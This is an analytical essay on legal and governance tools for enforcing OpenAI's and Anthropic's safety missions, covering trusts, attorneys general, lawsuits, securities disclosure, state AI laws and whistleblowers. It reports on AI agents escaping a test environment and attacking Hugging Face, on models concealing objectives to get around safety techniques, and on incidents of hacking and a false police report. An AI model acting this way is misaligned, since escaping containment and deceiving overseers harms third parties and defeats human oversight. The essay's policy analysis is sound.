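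A slow decision would still have some value. Anthropic sells access to its models and doesn't publish their weights, so a new board could withdraw the drug-finding model after its release. But the board couldn't take back instructions that someone had already copied, which might happen within a week.

Anthropic said in 2023 that it didn't expect the trust to intervene in day-to-day decisions. It expected the trustees to make sure leaders had an incentive to evaluate models carefully and not to put being first to market above everything else. On that view, trustees who had to replace directors in the middle of a release would already have failed, because they should have chosen directors who would stop it. This is a reasonable division of labor, but the trustees must judge years in advance how a director will behave under pressure.

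### Guardians whom nobody elected

Anthropic's defense of the trust starts from the harm that companies do to people who never deal with them. Customers, workers and suppliers can negotiate with a company or go elsewhere, but someone killed in a pandemic that a model helped to start had no such chance. Shareholders elect directors and can remove or sue them, and companies often pay them in stock, so directors have little reason to protect outsiders. Anthropic thinks these pressures are tolerable when a company does little harm to outsiders, but that AI could do an unusual amount. It therefore created the trust as what it called "a different kind of stockholder", which can reward or remove directors but doesn't profit when the share price rises.

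Anthropic's trust achieves this separation from money better than OpenAI's Foundation does. The trustees have no financial stake in Anthropic, while the Foundation's stake in OpenAI was worth about $190 billion at the company's March 2026 valuation. A delay that cut OpenAI's value by 5% would cost the Foundation more than $9 billion that it could have spent on curing diseases. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, the Foundation will also receive "significant additional equity" if the share price has risen more than tenfold after 15 years. Not For Private Gain raises the concern that this gives the Foundation a reason to favor speed when caution would be better for the public.

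OpenAI can answer that this money goes to charity rather than to the directors, and that the charter rule keeps it out of safety decisions. That makes the conflict milder than an ordinary investor's. But people can be just as tempted to take risks for a cause they believe in, and they may find that temptation harder to notice because giving in to it doesn't feel selfish.

People with no financial reason to please shareholders may also have no particular reason to please anyone else. Jill Horwitz, a law professor, asked in the Engadget article whether the people who appoint OpenAI's directors would be "self-perpetuating". The memorandum gives no one outside the Foundation's board a say in who joins it. At Anthropic, five trustees elect one another every year. Kevin Frazier told Stokel-Walker that choosing five people to oversee such important decisions is "a gamble of sorts on the character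 of those individuals". He added that the founders' part in choosing the first trustees could help preserve the mission, or raise doubts about the trustees' independence.

Morley and colleagues compare the way the trustees choose their successors to the way a hospital's board does. Many respected charities work this way, and most manage well enough without elections. But hospitals also face inspectors, licensing rules and malpractice suits. Laws and social norms haven't yet caught up with the technology the trustees oversee, as Anthropic itself said in 2023, so the choice of trustees matters more than it does at a hospital.

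Electing the trustees wouldn't obviously produce better ones. Shareholders would probably choose people who cared more about returns, and the public would find it hard to judge which candidates understand a biology test. Still, the trustees could answer to the public without being elected, for example by publishing their reasons when they appoint or remove a director and saying each year whether they think Anthropic has kept to its mission.

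The people a bad release would harm can't sue the trustees either. Morley and colleagues say that the trust agreement can be enforced by the company and by groups of shareholders who have held enough of its equity for long enough. So if the trustees were too timid to confront management, the people best placed to sue them would be management and the investors, who might not object to that timidity. The Foundation, by contrast, is a charity, and state attorneys general supervise charities on the public's behalf.

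## Enforcement by attorneys general and the courts

The Foundation's status as a charity affects who can sue OpenAI over its mission. A plaintiff needs standing, the right to bring a particular case. In a US federal court, that normally means showing a concrete injury that the defendant caused and the court could remedy. Someone who merely believes that OpenAI has stopped working for humanity has no such injury, even though the mission is meant to benefit everyone. A ChatGPT subscriber could sue over a false charge on her bill, but winning a refund would not enforce the mission.

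### Who can enforce a charity's purpose

A charity has no owners to sue its directors, and the people it is supposed to help are often too numerous or too loosely defined to organize. If each of them could sue, a charitable hospital might face lawsuits over its budget from any former patient. US states therefore rely mainly on the attorney general, the state's chief legal officer, to oversee charities. The attorney general can investigate a charity, object when it disposes of its assets and sue directors who misuse them. A charity's own directors can usually sue too, and in California the attorney general can authorize someone else to do so.

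OpenAI's nonprofit is incorporated in Delaware and has its offices in California, so the attorneys general of both states, Kathleen Jennings and Rob Bonta respectively, took an interest in it. San Francisco Foundation's *Petition Complaint to AG re Open AIs Violations of Charitable Trust* argued that Bonta had jurisdiction because OpenAI had built up its charitable assets in California and did most of its work there. One case it cited, *Lidow v. Superior Court*, was about a chief executive who claimed that a for-profit company had forced him out, so the precedent is less direct than the petition suggests. OpenAI negotiated with both states, and no court had to decide whether Bonta had jurisdiction.

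Bonta could sue the OpenAI Foundation for abandoning its charitable purpose, but he couldn't sue Anthropic for abandoning the benefit of humanity. No charity controls Anthropic, and Delaware lets only shareholders with enough stock enforce a PBC's duty to balance. Delaware's attorney general can ask a court to revoke the charter of a company that abuses its powers. A judge would be very unlikely to do that over a disagreement about how to balance three interests, and revocation would close Anthropic down rather than make it keep its promise. Both officials can still enforce laws that apply to every business, such as those against misleading customers.

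### How two attorneys general changed OpenAI's plan

In December 2024 OpenAI proposed to turn its commercial arm into a public benefit corporation (PBC) in which the nonprofit would own shares but no longer have control. OpenAI said it needed a different structure to raise more money.

States have often handled such conversions by making sure the charity gets a fair price. When Blue Cross of California, a nonprofit health insurer, became a for-profit company in the 1990s, the state required it to put more than $3 billion into two health foundations. On that model, the attorneys general would only have had to check that OpenAI's nonprofit received enough shares for what it gave up. Opponents objected that the nonprofit existed to control the company. While a charity that sells its hospital can pay for patients' treatment elsewhere, a charity that exists to make AGI safe can't easily buy back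 its influence once someone else controls the company building it.

In April 2025, more than 50 nonprofits, foundations and labor groups asked California Attorney General Bonta to investigate OpenAI's planned for-profit transition. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Coalition urges California attorney general to halt OpenAI’s for-profit transition* (2025), they wrote that the plan would give AI's benefits to "a handful of corporate investors and high-level employees". They also worried that other startups would begin as nonprofits to make individuals rich more quickly.

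In its *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025), sent to Bonta on 15 May, OpenAI replied that it was strengthening the nonprofit rather than selling it, and complained of "serious misconceptions" about its charitable focus. Ten days earlier, it had dropped the part of the plan that its opponents disliked most, announcing that the nonprofit would stay in control. OpenAI said it made that decision after hearing from civic leaders and talking to both attorneys general.

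Neither attorney general had sued, but they had leverage, partly because OpenAI faced a deadline. SoftBank, the lead investor in a $40 billion funding round, could invest less if OpenAI hadn't changed its structure by the end of 2025, so a long investigation could cost the company billions. The review also let the attorneys general raise concerns that had little to do with ownership. In September, after meeting OpenAI's lawyers in Wilmington, they warned the company about ChatGPT's safety, especially for children and teenagers (Associated Press, *California and Delaware AGs warn OpenAI over ChatGPT safety*, 2025).

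Bonta and Jennings accepted a revised plan in late October, on conditions that include the 2025 memorandum's rules on safety decisions. In the California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI’s Recapitalization Plan* (2025), Bonta listed the gains: charitable assets would serve their intended purpose, OpenAI would prioritize safety, and the company would stay in California.

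| | Old structure | First plan, December 2024 | Outcome, October 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the nonprofit control the company? | Yes | No | Yes, by appointing its directors |
| Are investors' profits capped? | Yes | No | No |
| What the nonprofit would receive | Everything above the caps | Shares, in an amount still to be decided | About 26% of the shares, plus a warrant |

Critics mostly compare the outcome with the old structure, and by that comparison the nonprofit lost its claim to profits above the caps and its reserved right to govern AGI. But it kept control that it would have lost under OpenAI's first plan. Both comparisons are fair, but the second better measures what the attorneys general achieved, because OpenAI would probably have carried out that plan if no one had stopped it. Bonta might have saved the caps by going to court, but he might also have lost and obtained no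 conditions at all.

The deal left the officials with much less leverage. Investors have since bought shares relying on the new structure and the state's approval of it, and reversing it would hurt them. A stock market listing would add many more such investors. EyesOnOpenAI, a coalition of critics, therefore asked Bonta in May 2026 to revisit the memorandum before OpenAI goes public. Teri Olle, whose organization belongs to the coalition, warned that until he did, the matter would remain "a potential liability for all current and future OpenAI investors", according to the Economic Security Project.

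The coalition also asked Bonta to look at OpenAI's contract with Cerebras. According to ArcaMax, the coalition called insiders' shares in the chipmaker "evidence of self-dealing" and cited the California rules for approving such transactions at nonprofits. Those rules govern charities, so they may not apply if the operating company signed the contract. The restructuring can therefore make it harder for the state to supervise OpenAI. The charity now controls the business but doesn't run it, and the business makes most of the decisions that worry critics.

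### Musk v. OpenAI

Elon Musk tried to enforce OpenAI's founding promise himself. He first sued in a California court in February 2024, withdrew the case, and sued again in federal court that August. In his *Second Amended Complaint Musk v. Altman* (2025), he accused OpenAI of "lying to donors, lying to members, lying to markets" and called it "fast becoming a fully for-profit subsidiary of Microsoft". The claim about Microsoft was exaggerated, since Microsoft held about 27% of the company after the restructuring and had no right to appoint its board.

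Musk's claims at trial were narrower than the rhetoric around the case. He said that his donations, about $38 million, had created a charitable trust, and that Altman, Brockman and OpenAI had breached it and unjustly enriched themselves. He accused Microsoft of helping them. He wanted the defendants to give up more than $100 billion, which he eventually said should go to OpenAI's nonprofit. He also asked the court to remove Altman and Brockman and undo the restructuring.

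Donors usually can't police a charity after giving it money. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers let Musk go to trial on the theory that he had donated to OpenAI for a specific purpose. The state's support would have made his case much easier, but California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, refused to join the suit in April 2025. TechRider's *Procurorul general din California refuză să se alăture procesului intentat de Musk*, relaying a Reuters story, reported that Bonta's office didn't see how the suit served the public and thought Musk wanted OpenAI's charitable assets for himself. Two months earlier, a group led by Musk had offered $97 billion for control of OpenAI. Musk's lawyer answered that Musk did not want to buy OpenAI if its nonprofit structure stayed as it was.

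Bonta had reason to suspect Musk's motives, because Musk owned a competing AI company. But a bad motive wouldn't make the claim false. Few people without a commercial interest could have paid for such a case, so if only disinterested donors could sue, almost all enforcement would fall to the attorney general.

On 18 May 2026 the jury found that Musk had sued too late. The jury was advisory because a judge decides claims of this kind, and Judge Gonzalez Rogers accepted its finding. Neither the jury nor the judge decided whether OpenAI had broken its promise. Musk had filed the federal case in August 2024, so whether he met the three-year deadline depended on what he knew, or should have known, by August 2021. OpenAI had set up its for-profit arm and taken Microsoft's first investment in 2019. Musk said he understood only later how far the company had moved from its mission.

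His appeal goes to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, where cases often take a year or more. He first has to overturn the finding on the deadline, and doing so would only allow a court to decide the merits.

The same deadline wouldn't have barred a suit by Bonta, because California gives its attorney general ten years to sue over the misuse of charitable assets. For decisions made in 2019, that period runs until 2029. This is a strong reason to leave challenges to slow changes of mission to an official, provided the official is willing to act. Bonta has made it harder for himself to act by formally agreeing not to object to the 2025 restructuring.

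Through exhibits and sworn testimony, Musk's suit still made a great deal of information public, including the original AGI clause, Microsoft's target return, Sutskever's memo and the safety committee's two formal delays. OpenAI had not volunteered most of it while people were arguing about the company's structure, and a future plaintiff or attorney general can use it.

### California's suit against OpenAI

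On 16 November 2026 Bonta sued the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group, the operating company. The case arose from the July incident in which OpenAI's agents escaped a test and attacked Hugging Face.

The California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* makes two claims. The first is under California's Unfair Competition Law, which forbids unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. Attorney General Bonta alleges that OpenAI assured the public it tested its models in secure environments with constant oversight, when it was breaking its own internal policies and missing signs that agents had escaped. The second claim is that the testing is a public nuisance, meaning conduct that harms or endangers a whole community, such as a factory polluting a town's air. Here the community is nearly everyone who depends on an internet-connected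 computer.

Courts disagree about how broadly public nuisance applies. A group of California cities and counties sued lead paint makers under the doctrine, and the companies settled for $305 million in 2019, nineteen years after the case began. Oklahoma's Supreme Court threw out a nuisance judgment over opioids in 2021 because it thought the doctrine didn't apply to the sale of a lawful product. OpenAI could make a similar argument about research. But Bonta's claim concerns intrusions into other people's systems, which are closer to a traditional nuisance than drug sales are.

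Bonta wants the court to order safer testing and make OpenAI return money and give up profits it gained through the alleged misconduct. He also wants penalties of $2,500 from each defendant for each violation, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*. The total depends on what the court counts as a violation. OpenAI has told Bonta's office that it lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. If each loss were one violation by both defendants, the penalties for 80 losses would be $400,000, about what OpenAI takes in every four minutes at its current revenue. If the court counted every misleading statement to a customer, the total could be far larger. Johnson & Johnson had to pay California about $302 million over its pelvic mesh implants because the courts counted some 240,000 misleading communications at $1,250 each.

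The injunction probably matters more than the money. An order to test "safely" would be too vague to enforce, so a judge would have to set specific requirements, such as isolated hardware, an outside monitor or a duty to report escapes within a day. OpenAI would then face punishment for contempt if it disobeyed. Few of the promises discussed so far have such a definite standard or direct consequence.

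In the opening pages of the complaint, Bonta argues that OpenAI endangered the public and made misleading statements about safety. Neither of his two claims is for breach of the 2025 memorandum or of the Foundation's charitable purpose, and he could bring both against a company that had never promised to benefit anyone. Yet he had signed what Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026) calls a binding agreement with security commitments. He may have judged these claims easier to prove, because he can rely on what OpenAI did and told people, without showing what its directors were thinking about. The suit won't test whether a court would make OpenAI keep its promise about AGI.

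It could, though, make the company's ordinary safety statements enforceable. If OpenAI loses the first claim, every AI company will have a reason to describe its safeguards accurately, and some may respond by promising less. Including the Foundation as a defendant is also awkward, because any penalty it pays would come out of money meant for charity.

OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, said that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a challenge every major AI laboratory has identified. Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) also reported his list of the company's steps since July, including stronger safeguards, published technical and independent reports, and a framework for identifying agents that depart from its instructions. Pointing to other companies with the same problem is a weak legal defense but a better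 policy argument, because an order against one company would slow its testing while its rivals carried on. Bonta said in September that he was also examining Anthropic, according to TheWrap's *California Sues OpenAI Over Alleged AI Cyberattacks, Safety Failures*. No court has ruled on his allegations.

### Other states, nonprofits and the FTC

In June 2026, Florida became the first state to sue OpenAI. The Next Web's *Florida becomes the first state to sue OpenAI, naming Altman personally* lists ten counts, including deceptive practices, negligence, product liability and public nuisance. Naming Altman could matter more than the number of counts, because the risk of having to pay personally gives a chief executive a reason for caution that a fine on the company doesn't. In October, eight more states, led by officials of both parties, sued over claims that ChatGPT had coached users to harm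 themselves or others, according to Reuters' *California takes OpenAI to court over rogue AI behaviour*.

Other officials have asked questions without suing. The Pennsylvania Attorney General's Office announced in *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* that fifteen states had jointly demanded an explanation of the July attack. The OpenAI Report Card notes that ten attorneys general asked the SEC to examine Altman's business dealings before OpenAI goes public.

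The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces federal consumer protection law, is investigating several AI companies. On 14 October it served OpenAI and Anthropic with formal demands for documents about safety incidents, privacy policies and safeguards. The inquiry covers Anthropic because the law against deceiving consumers applies whether or not a charity controls the company. The FTC usually can't fine a company for a first deceptive statement, but it can obtain an order and seek penalties if the company breaks it.

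Private organizations are also suing under the Unfair Competition Law. Four days before Bonta sued, Public Citizen and three other nonprofits filed Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) against Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and the SpaceX companies that now develop Musk's AI. The nonprofits' lawyers include Matthew Platkin, a former attorney general of New Jersey, and Tyler Whitmer, who co-wrote the Not For Private Gain review of the memorandum. The complaint lists incidents including an attempt to hack a university's digital library and a false report to the Philadelphia police.

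The nonprofits would first have to establish standing. Since 2004, private plaintiffs under this law have had to show that they lost money or property because of the practice, a requirement that doesn't apply to the attorney general. California's Supreme Court made this easier for organizations in 2023, when it held that staff time a medical association had spent countering an insurer's policy could count as a loss. The nonprofits could argue that they have diverted staff in the same way. If a court agrees, groups that represent the public will be able to challenge unsafe testing even when an attorney general chooses not to. They still couldn't use this law to enforce a charter's promise to humanity.

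### How far to rely on officials

An attorney general can demand evidence before suing and can ask a court for an order that protects people who have no dealings with the company. Shareholders and customers have no comparable combination of powers. But the dispute over the subpoena that California Attorney General Bonta served on OpenAI (California Department of Justice, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026) shows that a company can respond without disclosing much. In his complaint, Bonta says OpenAI sent only public information, "self-serving blog posts" and redacted copies of a few dozen outside messages. OpenAI says it has cooperated constructively. The lawsuit gives Bonta stronger tools for getting documents, though using them could take many months.

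Expertise is scarcer than legal authority. Eight lawyers appear under Bonta's name on the complaint, while OpenAI's *Statement of Recent Decision* (2025), a minor filing in the Musk case, names at least seven from two large private firms. The state can match those numbers in one case, but probably not in a case against each major laboratory. It also needs people who can tell a well-designed test environment from a leaky one. Pennsylvania's announcement said OpenAI had "released" the experimental model in July, when the company was testing it internally. An official who misunderstands the difference may ask for the wrong remedy.

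Voters elect the attorney general in both California and Delaware, which makes these officials more answerable to the public than a trustee or fund manager. Elections also push them toward harms that voters can picture. Nine states have sued over what ChatGPT told its users, but so far only California has sued over the escaped agents, although that problem could eventually endanger far more people. People outside California also have no vote for its attorney general, even though OpenAI's promise is to everyone.

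California also has a large financial stake in the AI industry. According to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public*, the industry attracted $366 billion of venture capital to the state in 2026, about half of it linked to OpenAI and Anthropic, and the money helped turn a budget deficit into a surplus. One of the concessions Bonta announced in 2025 was that OpenAI would stay in California. This did nothing for the charity's beneficiaries elsewhere, which suggests he was considering the state's economy. He still sued the company a year later, which is fairly good evidence that the state's interest in the industry doesn't prevent enforcement. But that interest might affect how hard he pushes for an order that would slow OpenAI down, or what he accepts in a settlement.

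The federal government may also limit the states. President Trump signed an executive order in 2025 aimed at blocking state AI safety laws, according to CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models*, and Bonta has opposed several federal attempts to stop states from regulating AI. A law that barred states from regulating AI models might weaken the nuisance claim, since a court order about testing closely resembles regulation. It would be less likely to affect a state's supervision of charities, which is much older than the AI industry and isn't specific to AI. That power could outlast the others, but of the two companies with a public benefit in their charters, it covers only OpenAI.

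## Disclosure, audits, employees and public pressure

California's power over charities doesn't extend to Anthropic, but the company has had a new duty to publish information since its listing in November. Before then, outsiders relied mostly on other people's documents to learn about it. Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up* counted 999 SEC filings from 1 January to 17 July 2026 that named Anthropic, none of them filed by Anthropic itself.

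Even Anthropic's charter was hard to find. Willison (2026) pointed out that a PBC doesn't have to file a public form with the tax authority every year, whereas OpenAI's nonprofit does. Zach Stein-Perlman, who tracks AI companies' safety commitments, obtained Anthropic's charters from the state of Delaware and shared them online. The 2021 version gave the company's purpose as developing AI "for the cultural, social and technological improvement of humanity", which Anthropic has since reworded.

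### What a listing forces into the open

After issuing its prospectus, a listed US company publishes quarterly financial reports and a fuller annual report with audited accounts. It must also report some events separately, such as the departure of a chief executive, usually within four business days.

Financial information can help outsiders judge whether a company will struggle to keep its promise. The L.A. Times calculated from Anthropic's prospectus that the company had committed to buy roughly $500 billion of chips and computing capacity. thezvi puts the figure at about $800 billion. Even the lower figure, spread evenly over ten years, would be $50 billion a year, or about 75% of Anthropic's annualized third-quarter revenue. Anthropic has to pay much of this whether or not it uses the computers, so holding back its best model for a year would be very expensive.

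The prospectus also contains admissions about safety. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, quotes a warning that Anthropic's models increasingly perform its research, "including our safety research". The models have become better at getting around some safety techniques, for example by concealing their objectives. Anthropic says that its ability to measure whether they behave as intended "may decline as a result". Officials and journalists can now ask the company what it is doing about these problems. Stavros Gadinis told Boston 25 News that he expects such questions to produce a lot more information, partly because companies want investors to trust them.

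### Risks to investors and risks to everyone else

Securities law mainly requires companies to disclose what is material, meaning what a reasonable investor would probably consider important. A company can leave a danger to the public out of its reports if the danger doesn't threaten the company's value. Anthropic took in $16.8 billion in the third quarter, so a safety failure that cost it $50 million would equal less than seven hours of revenue. Damage to its reputation might still make the failure material. But if the company stopped a dangerous mistake just in time and no outsider noticed, it probably wouldn't have to disclose it.

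The rule on reporting cyberattacks has a similar gap. It covers incidents that endanger the company's own systems or data. Anthropic would almost certainly have to tell investors if hackers stole Claude's weights, but this rule might not apply if Claude broke into a hospital's computers.

Anthropic's warnings about its mission also address investors' concerns. Its prospectus uses "Company Purpose" 42 times, by the L.A. Times' count, but the company cautions in it, "We cannot assure you that we will achieve our Company Purpose". This protects Anthropic against a shareholder who later claims it guaranteed success, but doesn't show how well the company is doing. In another passage, quoted in Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*, Anthropic says its models could develop too quickly for adequate safety measures, which "could adversely affect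 our business".

In *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, Chakravorti (2026) objects that the prospectus treats AI's harms only as risks to the company. The prospectus also lists Anthropic's public statements about AI's dangers as a risk, because they "may be used against us in litigation". Chakravorti, a dean at Tufts University, wants Anthropic to publish a second document on the risks to everyone else. He keeps a register of 103 such risks and found that the prospectus mentions overreliance on AI once and never mentions the loss of human skills. Anthropic could report these risks in the statement that it must send shareholders every two years as a public benefit corporation, but the law lets its board choose what to measure.

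Anthropic's risk section is longer than Meta's, which had only 15,600 words, but length is a poor measure of how frank the warnings are. *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026) called them the wildest in the history of public offerings, while thezvi thinks Anthropic was downplaying the danger "quite a lot" to sound like a normal company. Both judgments are reasonable. The warnings are extreme for a prospectus, but Dario Amodei has put the chance that AI destroys humanity at between 10% and 25%, and few people would guess that from a sentence saying advanced AI "could pose" existential risks.

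### The campaign for fuller disclosure by OpenAI

OpenAI's draft prospectus is still confidential. EyesOnOpenAI, the coalition that pressed California to intervene in the company's restructuring, wrote to the SEC asking it to make OpenAI disclose each governance risk and its potential cost to investors. In July, two coalition members, Aguilar and Bracy (2026), argued in *We got California to intervene about OpenAI’s corporate switch from nonprofit status* that the SEC should pause the offering or attach conditions to it until OpenAI makes those disclosures.

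Aguilar and Bracy say that no independent appraiser confirmed that the OpenAI Foundation received a fair price in the restructuring, so a court or regulator could order OpenAI to give it more shares. At the $1.25 trillion valuation that OpenAI has sought, an extra 5% would be worth more than $60 billion. Investors would want to know about that possibility. But the claim that OpenAI "broke the law" is too strong, because no court has ruled that it did.

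The coalition wants OpenAI's mission to restrain the company, but the SEC's job is to protect investors, so the coalition had to present the mission as a risk to investors. Fuller disclosure could still help the mission, because shareholders who had been warned that the mission might cost them money would have less reason to complain if it did. But disclosure would not make the Foundation more willing to use its power.

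The state attorneys general who wrote to the SEC about OpenAI in May had a good answer to a common objection to such complaints, that people who distrust a company needn't buy its shares. They said state pension funds would probably be "forced buyers" because pooled funds would include the company once it was listed, according to Bloomberg Government's *State Legal Leaders Seek SEC Probe of OpenAI's Public Offering*.

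Aguilar and Bracy say the SEC has proposed requiring less disclosure in higher-valued offerings. The SEC checks whether companies have told investors enough, but doesn't judge whether they are good for the world. SpaceX's offering went ahead in June despite a complaint from SOC Investment Group, which advises union-affiliated pension funds. According to Bloomberg Government's *SpaceX IPO Filing Draws Investor Scrutiny Over xAI Omissions*, the group said SpaceX had failed to disclose that most of xAI's co-founders had left.

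### When a false safety statement becomes securities fraud

Investors can sue a company that misleads them about safety. Under Rule 10b-5, the main federal rule against securities fraud, they have to prove that:

- the company made a false or misleading statement about something material;
- it knew the statement was misleading, or was reckless about it;
- they relied on the statement when they traded, which courts usually presume if the shares trade in an efficient market;
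- they lost money because the truth came out.

If Anthropic falsely claimed that an outside laboratory had tested its drug-finding model, and its shares fell after a newspaper exposed the lie, investors who bought shares between the claim and the exposure would have a strong case. They would probably lose if Anthropic had said only that it "takes safety seriously", because courts treat such statements as puffery, too vague for a reasonable investor to rely on. Most of the promises in AI companies' mission statements would also count as puffery.

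Amodei's pledge to pace development until Anthropic is confident its systems are safe falls in between. In the 2015 *Omnicare* case, the US Supreme Court held that a statement of opinion can mislead investors if the speaker doesn't believe it or leaves out facts that undermine its basis. If Amodei announced he was confident in a model after his staff had told him its safeguards didn't work, investors might have a claim. They would need internal documents to prove it, and they normally can't demand these until a judge has let the case proceed.

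The law gives companies a reason to be accurate about safety, but they can also reduce their risk by saying less about it. The Supreme Court held in 2024 that pure silence isn't fraud under this part of the rule, even when the company had a duty to disclose. An investor has to identify a statement that the missing fact made misleading.

Buyers in a public offering have an easier route because they generally don't have to prove that the company intended to mislead them, only that the prospectus contained a material falsehood. In March 2026 a court dismissed fraud claims against the software company C3.ai, but not a narrow claim about its offering documents, according to The Legal 500's *When AI Hype Meets The Courtroom* (2026).

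Investors are filing more AI-related suits. Cornerstone Research, a consulting firm, counted 7 in 2023, 16 in 2025 and 15 in the first half of 2026. Most accuse companies of exaggerating what their AI can do or hiding what it costs. Judges have dismissed several. In August, a court dismissed one against TELUS International because the company had the AI capabilities it had described in general terms.

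The closest case to a safety claim is against Evolv Technologies, which sells AI-powered weapons scanners. Investors alleged that it had overstated how well the scanners worked and improperly recorded revenue. Evolv agreed to pay $15 million and asked a court to approve the settlement in April 2026. The money would go to investors, not to people harmed after the scanners failed, such as a student in Utica, New York, who was stabbed in 2022 with a knife that one of the scanners had missed.

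A much larger case shows that investors can win money over safety statements. Massey Energy, a coal company, told investors that its safety record was better than the industry average. An explosion killed 29 of its miners in 2010, and the company that had bought Massey later paid investors $265 million. The miners' families had to bring their own claims.

The prospect of such suits can also discourage an AI company from delaying a model for safety. *Alphabet Investors Sue Over Gemini 3.5 Pro Delay* (Levine, 2026) describes a proposed class action accusing Alphabet of promising a June launch for Gemini 3.5 Pro while training results were disappointing. A developer that announced a date and then held a model back for safety might face a similar suit. It could avoid this by not promising dates, but a company that has already promised one has a reason to release on time.

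The SEC can bring its own cases. It brought none focused on AI claims in the first half of 2026 and then three in August and September, according to The Legal 500's *Three New SEC Cases Show Continued Scrutiny Of AI-washing Claims* (2026). Two were about trading platforms that allegedly didn't exist, the third was about a marketplace for AI models, and none addressed whether a powerful model was safe.

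### State laws on published safety policies

Three states have passed laws aimed at public safety. Under California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, the largest AI developers must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and follow it. They must also publish a report with each new frontier model (a model trained with an exceptionally large amount of computing power). The law forbids materially false statements about catastrophic risk, and the state can enforce this ban without proving that an investor lost money. New York's RAISE Act is similar and takes effect in January 2027.

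| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|
| What large developers must publish | A safety framework, and a report on each new frontier model | A safety framework and information about how they apply it |
| Deadline for reporting a serious incident to the state | 15 days, or 24 hours if someone faces an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 72 hours |
| Who enforces it | The state attorney general | The state attorney general |
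| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones |

Under these laws, an official can sue a company for breaking its published policy, when previously the company risked only embarrassment. If Anthropic said in its framework that it would run a certain test before each release, then skipped the test for the drug-finding model, California could sue even if no one had been hurt.

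Under SB 53, a company can still weaken its own framework, but it must publish any material change within 30 days and explain its reasons. In February, Anthropic could therefore drop its pledge to pause development without breaking this law, as long as it did so openly. The fines are also very small for companies of this size, which would probably worry more about a lawsuit and the documents it made public.

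The definition of a reportable incident is narrow too. As enacted, SB 53 covers a loss of control that causes death or injury, and some cases in which a model deceives its developer to escape monitoring. OpenAI's agents are not known to have injured anyone when they broke into Hugging Face, so the law probably did not require OpenAI to report the break-in, one of the most serious AI accidents so far.

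Neither law makes a company hire an outside auditor, but Illinois's SB 315 requires audits from 2028. An audit could establish whether a company ran the tests it promised, which outsiders often can't tell. It would be less useful for judging whether those were the right tests, because experts still disagree about how to measure a model's safety. Financial auditors, by contrast, work from detailed accounting rules.

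Auditors also need to be independent. Arthur Andersen earned $52 million in fees from the energy company Enron in 2000, and approved its accounts before Enron collapsed in 2001. An AI company that chose and paid its own auditor could replace a strict one with a more lenient one. The audits would be more reliable if a state official chose the auditor or had to approve a change of auditor.

### The White House accord

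The federal government has so far relied on a voluntary agreement. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed an accord on what Trump calls "super intelligence". The accord commits the companies to internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee. CBS News reported that the document describes itself as a "joint commitment" and a "statement of principles".

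The accord could bring in auditors sooner than Illinois will, and it applies to companies wherever they operate. But the accord sets no penalty for a breach, and no one can sue over one. Outsiders can also tell much more easily whether a company has an auditor than whether the auditor is any good.

Other laws could make the accord partly enforceable. If a listed company falsely told investors that an outside auditor had checked its safety controls, those who lost money could sue for fraud. The FTC could act if the company misled its customers. Neither investors nor the FTC could bring such a case against a company that never hired an auditor and never claimed to have one.

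### Employees who report dangers

Auditors may see only what managers show them, so oversight depends heavily on whether employees can report a danger safely. SB 53 protects employees who assess or manage the most serious risks. Such an employee may go to the attorney general, a federal authority or certain people inside the company if she has reasonable cause to believe that the company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to public safety from a catastrophic risk. She can sue if the company retaliates. Large developers must also provide an anonymous reporting channel and share the reports with their directors.

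A reckless release may be legal. Most whistleblower laws protect people who report a violation of law, so they wouldn't cover an engineer who warned that a lawful release could help start a pandemic. SB 53 protects such warnings, but it doesn't cover everyone. A salesperson who discovered that a customer was misusing a model would probably have to rely on other laws.

When Anthropic went public, its roughly 5,300 employees gained another protection. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 forbids listed companies from retaliating against employees who report suspected fraud on shareholders. The SEC also pays whistleblowers 10% to 30% of the penalties it collects in successful cases worth more than $1 million. An employee who knew that the prospectus misdescribed a safety test could use these laws, but one who thought an honest test was inadequate probably couldn't.

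Employees may also stay quiet to protect their money. Until 2024, people leaving OpenAI risked losing shares they had already earned if they refused to sign an agreement not to criticize the company. The news site Vox revealed this in May 2024. Altman said he was embarrassed by the provision, and within about a week OpenAI was releasing former employees from it.

### What letters and campaigns have changed

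Publicity almost certainly caused OpenAI to drop that provision. It had been in place for years, but OpenAI gave it up within days of the report, and Altman responded directly to the criticism. Keeping it would have done the company little harm if no one had complained.

Google's employees had an even larger success in 2018. About 4,000 of them signed a letter against a Pentagon contract to analyze drone footage, and some resigned. Google decided not to renew the contract, and the head of its cloud business reportedly told staff that the backlash had been terrible for the company. Google then published the AI principles that ruled out weapons. But the employees had no power to keep the ban in place, and Google removed it seven years later.

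The effect of "Pacing the Frontier", an open letter of July 2026, is much harder to determine. In September Amodei published an essay with almost the same title, "We Must Pace the Frontier", and committed Anthropic to letting outside evaluators work inside the company. Altman said OpenAI would match this. The letter came first and may have influenced them. But OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, also in July, and state officials began investigating soon afterward, so both companies had other strong reasons to act.

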